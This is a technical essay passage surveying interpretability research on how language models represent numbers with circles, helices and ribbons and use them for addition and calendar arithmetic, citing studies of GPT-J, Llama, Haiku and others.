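### Fitting one shift map

The most direct test is to fit one affine map that takes each number's vector to the next number's vector. With enough dimensions, such a map can fit even random vectors exactly. For example, the numbers from 0 to 99 give only 99 steps, and one map can match them all in a space of 4,096 dimensions. To be evidence of symmetry, the map therefore has to work on numbers left out of the fit.

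Taking the map's tenth power is a stricter test, because small errors add up. A map that turns a circle by 35 degrees instead of 36 is only 1 degree short after one step but 10 degrees short after ten.

Noise can make this test misleading, because ordinary regression shrinks its predictions when its input vectors are noisy. If noise makes up 10% of their variance, the fitted map shrinks a circle by about 10% at each step, leaving 35% of the radius after ten steps. A perfect circle would then look like an inward spiral. Allowing only maps that preserve length avoids this problem, but it also hides any real change in radius.

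Juan and colleagues used length-preserving maps in Gemma 4 12B to compare calculations written as text with the same calculations shown as images. They fitted a map and a single scale factor to convert the change from one answer to another in one format into the same change in the second format. On problems left out of the fit, the converted changes had on average 91% of the effect on Gemma's answers that the second format's own changes had, compared with 96% for an unrestricted linear map. Gemma therefore keeps nearly the same proportions between numbers in both formats. But the experiment doesn't test whether one map can take every number to the next, as a shift map must.

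### Averaging over the group

The averaging test of Storan and colleagues needs no fitted map. It replaces each entry of M, the table of how often words occur together compared with chance, with

(1/|G|) Σ M(g·x, g·y)

The sum runs over all members g of the group G, and |G| is the number of members. For the months, the formula replaces the entry for January and March with the average over all twelve pairs that are two months apart.

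In 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text, these averages explained 87% of the variance. We would expect about 8% if the entries were unrelated to the calendar. If the months formed an open row, with similarity falling by the same amount for each month between them, the averages would explain 30% of the variance among pairs of different months. The statistics are much closer to a cycle than to a row. In the word vectors computed from them, the median step between consecutive months was 31 degrees on the largest circle, compared with an ideal 30. On the circle that goes around twice a year, it was 66 degrees, compared with an ideal 60.

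Storan and colleagues also studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Averaging over transpositions, which move a chord up or down, reduced the table from 300 independent entries to 26 and explained 83.0% of the variance. Adding inversions, which swap major and minor chords, left 19 entries and still explained 82.2%. None of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords explained nearly as much.

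The unexplained 18% may be mostly noise. On chorales left out of the fit, the 19 averages predicted the statistics about as well as the full table did, or better. If the departures from symmetry were large and consistent across chorales, the full table should have predicted better.

Simulation is another way to estimate the effect of noise. Storan and colleagues computed vectors for stars and constellations from four astronomy books and compared them with the objects' true positions in the sky. The average cosine similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.92 for vectors from Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. They then simulated books of the same length whose statistics had exact rotational symmetry. The real books scored higher than about 93% of the simulated ones, so their low score is not evidence against symmetry. The simulations suggested that matching the model's score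 would take 32 to 64 times as much text.

Mistral's vectors are not perfectly symmetric either. Averages over pairs of objects at similar angular distances explained 49% of the variance in the vectors' similarities, compared with 0.2% when the objects were shuffled. One of the strongest directions mainly separates stars from constellations, a distinction unrelated to position in the sky, and more data would not remove this departure from symmetry.

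Storan and colleagues did not apply the method to whole numbers. One could do so by averaging the dot products of a model's number vectors over all pairs with the same difference. The result would show how much of the similarity between two numbers depends on their difference alone.

### Counting the characters in a line

Language models also represent numbers that never appear in their input. Emails and source code often have a maximum line length, so to predict a line break, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied this count in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

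Researchers averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages, and the counts formed a twisting curve much like a helix in the first three. A linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, although the curve is far from straight.

To test whether the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for the true count with the one for another count. Replacing only the six-dimensional part changed where Haiku broke the line.

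The curve along which Haiku represents counts is not exactly symmetric, because Haiku represents large counts less sharply than small ones. Gurnee and colleagues found ten components of the model's activity that each respond to a range of counts, with wider ranges at larger counts. They compared the principal components with the same number of Fourier waves, which would explain equal variance on an exactly symmetric cycle. The waves explained at most 10% less, and the researchers attribute the gap to the widening ranges. This close match is only weak evidence of symmetry, since PCA tends to find waves in any sequence that changes gradually.

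Better evidence comes from the model's attention heads, which compare the current position with earlier ones. Some heads in Haiku compare the current count with the length of earlier lines. The model represents both quantities on similar curves, and a head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line length. The head then responds most strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its length.

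This works because a single linear map, the shift map, can slide the curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues point out that strongly curved paths do not generally have such a map. The symmetry is therefore inexact but good enough for the model to use over a wide range of counts.

Llama 3.1 70B has the same arrangement. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave the model prompts containing several random strings of equal length, between 5 and 49 characters. Three attention heads compared the position in the current string with the length of the earlier strings. The representations of position and length lay on similar curves, and a position matched a length best when the two were equal.

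### A helix that never completes a turn

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, measured how closely Llama 3.1 8B's representation of the character count follows an ideal helix. They fitted a helix with one circle and one straight direction to the vectors of individual tokens. They also tested two fine-tuned versions of the model. One was trained to predict text with regular line breaks, and the other was trained only to move its internal vectors towards the ideal helix, with no feedback on its predictions.

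| Model | R², counts 20–150 | R², counts 20–300 | Average line-break error, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.18 | 13.5 |
| Trained on the task | 0.73 | 0.19 | 4.6 |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 0.34 | 7.3 |

The fitted helix has a period of 155 characters, so counts from 20 to 150 cover only 84% of a turn, too little to show repetition. Over a longer range, R² falls sharply because the curve does not make a second turn. The vectors for character counts therefore follow a helix-like arc but lack the repetition that makes the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 interesting.

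Over the shorter range, noise may explain much of the shortfall from a perfect fit. Todd and colleagues calculated R² from individual tokens, so it falls when tokens with the same count have different vectors. Training on the helix was meant to halve this scatter and make the helix 1.2 times as large. If scatter accounted for all the unexplained variance, these two changes would raise the explained variance from 0.69 to 0.99 and cut the unexplained variance from 0.31 to 0.08. R² would then be 0.93, the measured value, even if the shape of the curve had not improved.

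The shape seems to matter a little. When Todd and colleagues used an ideal helix as the target, the error was 7.3 characters, compared with 9.0 when they used an enlarged copy of the model's own curve. In a similar experiment on questions about months, accuracy was 73.3% with ideal circles and 61.9% with enlarged copies of the model's own.

But a cleaner helix is not enough to make the model accurate. Training on the task gave the lowest error while hardly changing the fit. Copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced its error only slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

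### Ribbons and tori at the equals sign

Kumar and colleagues made the broadest comparison of shapes for arithmetic. They studied 108 quantities that arise in adding or multiplying two numbers below 100, such as the numbers, their digits, the carries and the digits of the answer. They recorded the residual stream at the equals sign in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using only problems the model got right.

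Each combination of model, task, layer and quantity was a separate case, analyzed in three versions: with the original vectors, with vectors rescaled to the same length, and with vectors from which the output direction for the answer had been removed. Four tests were then applied.

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Look for directions in which the average vectors for different values differ more than in shuffled data | 1,445 of 1,620 cases with the original vectors |
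| Shape | Compare six named shapes with a smooth cubic curve | Ribbon best in 1,208 of 1,457 cases, torus in 230 |
| Ownership | Remove the directions of related quantities and fit the shape again | 253 of 1,330 cases |
| Causal use | Remove the shape's directions and measure the change in the answer's logit | About 42% of 1,330 cases |

A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the number, and a torus combines two circles with different periods. To compare shapes, Kumar and colleagues calculated how probable the vectors were under each shape, averaging over the ways of placing it in the space. This penalizes shapes for unneeded flexibility. In 338 cases, the best shape was clearly ahead of the next best and passed further checks for accuracy and stability, and in all of them it was a ribbon or a torus.

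### What a changing radius does to the shift map

For a ribbon with one period, six values describe the number n:

(1, n, cos θn, sin θn, n cos θn, n sin θn)

Here θ is the angle per step, 36 degrees for a period of 10. The first four values are those of an ordinary helix. The last two describe a circle whose radius grows with n. For the fifth value, the next step gives

(n + 1) cos θ(n + 1) = n cos θ(n + 1) + cos θ(n + 1)

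The right-hand side is a fixed combination of the last four values for n, by the trigonometric addition formulas. The same is true of the sixth value, so an exact shift map still exists and Z acts on the ribbon, but the map is no longer a rigid motion.

| Shape | Effect of one step | Effect of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Torus with periods 10 and 5 | Rotates both circles | Returns every point to its place |
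| Helix with period 10 | Rotates the circle and advances along the line | Restores the angle but not the position on the line |
| Ribbon with period 10 | Rotates, advances and changes the radius | Restores the angle but neither the position nor the radius |

Removing the magnitude direction from a helix leaves a circle on which Z/10 acts. Removing it from a ribbon leaves 7, 17 and 27 at different distances from the center, so we would also have to remove the growing circle.

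Translation symmetry fails too. Suppose the radius grows from 1 at n = 0 to 2 at n = 100. If we ignore the straight direction, the points for 0 and 5 are 2.05 apart, while those for 90 and 95 are 3.85 apart.

The shift map also needs all six values. If a model puts the constant and growing circles in the same plane, the numbers form a spiral. No affine map of that plane can map every number to the next one, because the radius would have to grow by a different factor at each step. A researcher who looks at too few dimensions could therefore miss a shift map that exists in the full space.

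Tori were often the best shape for last digits, as we would expect if Z/10 acts on them. But in Llama, ribbons were best even for the last digit of the answer. On a ribbon, the step from 9 back to 0 differs from the other nine steps, so Llama's representation of last digits seems to have two ends instead of closing into a loop.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the changing radius may arise because the model is already preparing its output at the equals sign. But ribbons were best in 83% of the cases that reached the ownership test, whether or not the answer's output direction was removed from the vectors, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

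The results don't show how much the radius changes. With thousands of problems per case, even a small change can produce overwhelming evidence for a ribbon. The comparison also used only a helix with one circle, not the helix with four, so a ribbon may fit better partly because its two extra functions make up for the missing circles.

### Which shapes belong to the quantity itself?

A shape can appear in the vectors for one quantity because the model represents a related quantity. For example, the vectors for the last digit of a product such as 23 × 17 may form a circle only because the model represents the product of the factors' last digits, here 3 × 7. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the shape increased. They called the shape "owned" if the evidence increased and "inherited" otherwise.

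By this rule, 81% of the shapes were inherited. None of the 217 shapes for the carries and the answer's digits were their own, compared with 25 of the 124 shapes for the original numbers.

The rule is strict. Removing directions usually removes much of the signal, which tends to weaken the evidence for any shape, and a shape counts as inherited even if it would still be the best description afterwards. The removed directions may also belong partly to the quantity itself. Conversely, a shape can count as owned because the list of related quantities was incomplete. The 81% figure therefore depends heavily on the definition of ownership.

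The causal test replaced the part of each vector that lay along the shape's directions, of which there were at most five, with its average over all problems. This reduced accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 points when the same was done to all the directions that carried the quantity. The shape's directions therefore accounted for 61% of the effect, with shares of 69% in GPT-J, 60% in Pythia and 42% in Llama.

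A shape passed if removing its directions changed the answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than removing random directions did. Inherited shapes, which come from another quantity, passed about as often as owned shapes (42% and 41%), so a model's answer can depend on the directions of an inherited shape.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. One was the sum of the two tens digits in layer 20 of GPT-J during addition. Its 19 possible values go around a ribbon twice, with the radius growing along the way. Removing the ribbon's directions reduced accuracy by 35.5 points.

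A case had to pass a strict threshold on every test to count, so the shapes that failed may still be real. The 46 cases that passed come from only 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, and they are not independent, because the same quantity can pass at several layers and in several versions of the vectors. All the results concern a single position, the equals sign, so they don't describe the number vectors at earlier positions, where the evidence for the helix is strongest.

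Neither the causal test nor the removal of the helix's directions from GPT-J can show how the points in those directions are arranged. To test the symmetry, researchers would have to move a vector along the ribbon by a fixed number of steps and check whether the answer changed by the same number.

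## Does the model compute with the circles, the magnitude or both?

In the models studied most closely, addition depends on both the circles and the magnitude. The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit of the answer, and a component that changes slowly with the number's size determines which number with that last digit is the answer. This component could be a straight direction or a wave with a long period. There is good evidence for these two roles, but researchers disagree about how models combine the two numbers they are adding.

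### Why neither is enough

Goodfire works through 6 + 8 one circle at a time. On the circle of period 2, 6 and 8 are both at position 0, and these positions add up to 0. On the circle of period 5, they are at positions 1 and 3, which add up to 4. On the circle of period 10, they are at positions 6 and 8, which add up to 14 and wrap around to 4. The numbers 4, 14, 24, 34 and so on fit all three results. An estimate of the sum that is off by less than 5 is enough to select 14. Without the circles, the estimate would have to be accurate to within half a unit.

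Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models don't simply add along a line because noise would make the results too inaccurate. In preliminary tests, they found GPT-J's straight direction so noisy that adding along it would have been considerably less accurate than the model is.

To see how the parts work together, suppose each circle of period T adds cos(2π(k − 14)/T) to the score of a candidate answer k.

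| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2.00 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

The circle of period 100 hardly separates 14 from 13, but the circles with shorter periods do so easily. Those circles give the same score to 14 and 24, which the period-100 circle separates. Separating 14 from 114 requires a straight direction or a wave whose period does not divide 100.

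The straight direction added little when Kantamneni and Tegmark patched artificial number vectors into GPT-J, partly because they replaced only numbers below 100. In that range, the circle of period 100 never repeats, so it can substitute for the magnitude.

### Filtering out slow or fast waves

Zhou and colleagues tested the two roles in 2024 by removing one kind of wave at a time. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it was 99.7% accurate. They then converted the output of every attention and MLP layer into scores for the numbers 0 to 520, and split these scores into waves.

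For the sum 15 + 93 = 108, most MLP layers raised the scores of numbers near 108, while the MLP in layer 33 favored even numbers. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answers were often within 10 of the right one but seldom exact. The five largest waves in the final scores were enough to single out 108.

The filters removed either the slow waves, with periods above about 10.4, or the fast ones, which include periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

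| Filtered layers | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the two roles. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6.

This is strong evidence that the fine-tuned model needed both kinds of information. It doesn't show what form the magnitude took, because a straight line has most of its power at long periods, so the filter would remove much of it along with any slow waves. Zhou and colleagues also concluded that MLP layers estimate the size while attention layers compute the last digit. That division doesn't seem to be general, since in GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B the MLP layers do most of the computation with the circles too.

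### The Clock in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by rotating one number's circles by the other number's angles, much as Nanda and colleagues' small network did for addition mod 113. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) named this method the Clock.

GPT-J first represents each number as a helix at that number's own token. Attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, then copy both helices to the last token. Patching 20 of the model's 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices of the two numbers. Five, mostly in layers 24–26, write the answer's helix directly to the output. The other four, in layers 15–18, do some of both.

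The MLPs do most of the remaining computation, and 11 of the 28 account for 95% of their combined effect. From layer 14 to layer 18, their outputs increasingly resemble a helix for a + b and affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the MLPs use that helix to raise the score of the right answer directly. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b reproduces the effect of the last token's vector better than the vector's first 27 principal components do.

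Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at individual neurons, the simple units inside an MLP. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. They modeled the weighted sum as

N(a, b) = Σ [c(t) t + Σ c(T, t) cos(2π(t − d(T, t))/T)]

The outer sum runs over t = a, b and a + b, and the inner sum over the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. This gives 27 constants to fit for each neuron. The formula was applied to 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. With all other neurons held at their averages, these were enough for the model to complete 80% of the problems. When the formula's values replaced the real ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. Neurons in layers 14–18 depended mainly on the terms in a and b, and later neurons on the terms in a + b.

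These fits are good evidence about what the neurons read, but weaker evidence about how the neurons produce the new helix, because a formula with 27 constants could partly fit many kinds of neuron, including one that responds only when a is even and b is small.

### The step nobody has isolated

Adding magnitudes is easy for a model that adds vectors. If the heads copy two numbers onto the same straight direction, the positions add up by themselves. Circles are harder, because the sum of two points on a circle is usually not on the circle. To add the angles α and β, a model has to multiply:

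cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On the circle of period 10, 6 is at 216 degrees, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 8 is at 288 degrees, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The angle-addition formula for cosine gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81, and the one for sine gives −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59. The point (−0.81, 0.59) is at 144 degrees, the position of 4.

Kantamneni and Tegmark think that GPT-J uses identities like these, but they could not find the multiplication in the model and say they don't know the exact mechanism. They also say the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses at once. They suggest that the answer helix fits less well in Llama 3.1 8B because that model has a different kind of MLP.

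### The Pizza

There is a way to add on circles without multiplying the coordinates first. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that small networks trained on modular addition often use the average of the two points:

½(cos α + cos β) = cos((α − β)/2) cos((α + β)/2)

½(sin α + sin β) = cos((α − β)/2) sin((α + β)/2)

The average points at half the total angle. For 6 and 8, this is 252 degrees, and doubling it gives 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn. For 1 and 3, the average is at 72 degrees, which also doubles to 144. Sums that end in 4 therefore lie in two opposite directions, which the network has to treat as equivalent, and it does this in the MLP.

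Unlike the Clock, the Pizza works poorly for some pairs of numbers, because the length of the average depends on the difference between them. For 2 and 7, which are opposite each other on the circle of period 10, the average is at the center and carries no information about the sum. The network has to use other circles for such pairs.

*The Clock and the Pizza* reports sharp transitions between the two methods as the network's width and attention strength change. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel. If small networks can solve one narrow task in different ways, finding circles in a language model is not enough to identify its method.

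*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two methods are versions of the same algorithm. In this account, each neuron responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which the paper calls an approximate coset, a looser version of a residue class. The network adds up the neurons' contributions, and the right answer is the only number that scores highly on every circle, much like 14 in the example above.

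They also proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for addition mod 1,000, six circles with randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. Twelve are enough for addition mod 1,000,000. This makes it less surprising that a large model uses only a few circles. But the theory covers only addition that wraps around, and it doesn't show how a particular model carries out the steps.

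### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model computes 8 + 6 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate six steps from August, even though the months form a circle of twelve in its vectors.

The researchers first located the calculation with distributed alignment search, a method for finding a small subspace of the residual stream that holds one part of the question. If a subspace holds the starting month, copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the number of steps succeeded 93–99% of the time across months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting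 month worked far less often, but the researchers could now swap the answer itself.

At that point, the last token's vector did not yet contain a circle of months for the answer. Such a circle appeared reliably only in layers 22–25, so the addition probably doesn't use it.

Feucht and colleagues then patched between different kinds of question to find out what layer 18 had computed. When they copied the answer's subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", which is month 14 if the count continues past December. The patch worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching. It succeeded at least 40% of the time for each of the three kinds of cyclic question.

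The reverse patch, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, made the model answer 14 rather than 2 or "February". Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both correspond to September. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave the expected sum or a number exactly 100 higher, and it never answered with a month. Even when Llama got the original question wrong, as with "twenty months after October" (10 + 20 = 30), the patch produced the right sum in 63% of cases. Many of its errors therefore seem to arise when it converts the sum back into a month.

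The pattern of errors supports this. The table shows Llama's accuracy according to how far the sum extends past the end of the cycle.

| Question | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

If the model rotated around a circle of twelve months, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". Questions that pass the end of the year may also be rarer in training text, so the table alone is weak evidence against rotation. The table and the patching results together make it very unlikely that this model rotates around the months' own circle.

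### Answers that are 100 too high

Patching from "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes 114 became the more probable of the two. We would expect this if the patched vector specified the sum only by its positions on the six circles that Feucht and colleagues recovered from Llama. The circles have periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so numbers that differ by a multiple of 100, such as 14 and 114, have the same position on every circle.

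Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama leaves the hundreds digit undetermined in these questions because the sums are always small. In ordinary addition, it was right on 97% of sums that ranged up to 200, so it must have had some way to tell 14 from 114, which the six circles can't do. The missing information probably lies in the same subspace, because swapping its contents in ordinary addition transferred the whole answer 97% of the time. The subspace had 16 dimensions in that task, and six circles take up at most 12, which leaves room for a magnitude direction or for waves of other periods.

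### The 28 neurons

The MLP in layer 18 has more than 14,000 neurons, but Feucht and colleagues found that 28 of them account for most of its effect on addition. They selected the neurons whose outputs overlapped most with the answer's subspace, choosing the cutoff by eye. They then measured accuracy with only these neurons active in that MLP, with only these switched off, and with the signs of their activations reversed.

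| Task | Normal | Only the 28 active | The 28 off | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |

The neurons form six groups, one for each period. Neurons in the period-5 group become active at every fifth sum and write to the circle of period 5. For "four hours after 18:00", their outputs add up to an arrow that points at 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The groups for periods 2, 10 and 20 also point to the right positions on their circles.

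Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Switching off just those two moved probability from the right month to its neighbors, which have the wrong parity. This supports the idea that circles with short periods separate nearby answers that circles with longer periods don't separate clearly.

Unlike GPT-J's MLP neurons, each of Llama's computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth threshold, and multiplies the results, which provides the multiplication that the Clock needs. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. In one neuron of the period-5 group, the first factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. In ordinary addition, however, both factors in all 28 neurons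 respond to both numbers.

The list of neurons is probably incomplete. When only the 28 listed neurons were active, the extra errors came mostly from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that some neurons with long periods are missing. The study therefore gives a better explanation of how Llama finds the last digit than of how it finds the sum's size.

Steering with the circles gave inconsistent results across questions, even when the circles were enlarged to ten times their normal size. It worked well on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Swapping a whole subspace didn't require this enlargement. Either the subspace contains something important besides the circles, or the probes found directions that only partly match the ones that later layers use. For this reason, Goodfire calls its account of the mechanism compelling but incomplete.

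The results for weekdays are the least tidy. Patching from weekday questions into addition gave sums that were 4 too high, as if Llama represented Monday as 5 instead of 1. Steering worked best when the researchers counted Saturday as 0, which they could not fully explain. The two results may be consistent. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and the sums from 10 to 16 stand for Saturday to Friday. The researchers steered weekdays using only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, where 10 to 16 have the same positions as 0 to 6, so Saturday would match 0.

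### The weekday circle

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) changed how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" by moving a point around a circle of seven weekdays.

They found the circle within the first five principal components of the vectors at the weekday's token. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the point to Thursday's position on the circle and set everything else in the vector to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers' scores almost as much as replacing the entire vector. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the predicted day depended mainly on the angle. Results for months were broadly similar.

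This shows that the model can take the starting day from the weekday circle, but not that it adds by rotating around that circle, because the interventions took place at the weekday's own token, before the model combined the day with the number of days. Their effect faded at layers 15–17, where the model copies the day to the last token, just before the layer in which Feucht and colleagues found the addition.

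The two studies are therefore compatible. Llama could read "August" from a circle of twelve, convert it to 8, add 6 using decimal circles, and convert 14 back to a month. Since Engels and colleagues removed nearly everything except the circle, the later layers must be able to work out the day's number from its position on the circle. A model can have these circles without being able to calculate with them. GPT-2 also has circles for weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly.

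### A collection of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models add by using many simple rules rather than a single algorithm. In their account, each rule raises the scores of some answers when the input fits a pattern. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

One example is how Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer has a particular remainder when divided by a given number. No single neuron determines the answer, but several of them raise the score of 158.

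The study covered Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model were enough for arithmetic. The researchers assigned 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The effect on other problems was usually smaller.

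The 91% figure is less decisive because Nikankin and colleagues defined the types after looking at the neurons, and counted a match when 60% of a neuron's strongest inputs fit the rule. Their explanation of the model's mistakes also only partly succeeds. Problems that Llama got wrong involved more heuristic neurons, on average, than those it got right, although the neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong.

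They accept that models use periodic features but regard them as only part of the mechanism. I think the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, at least for the last stage of the calculation. -
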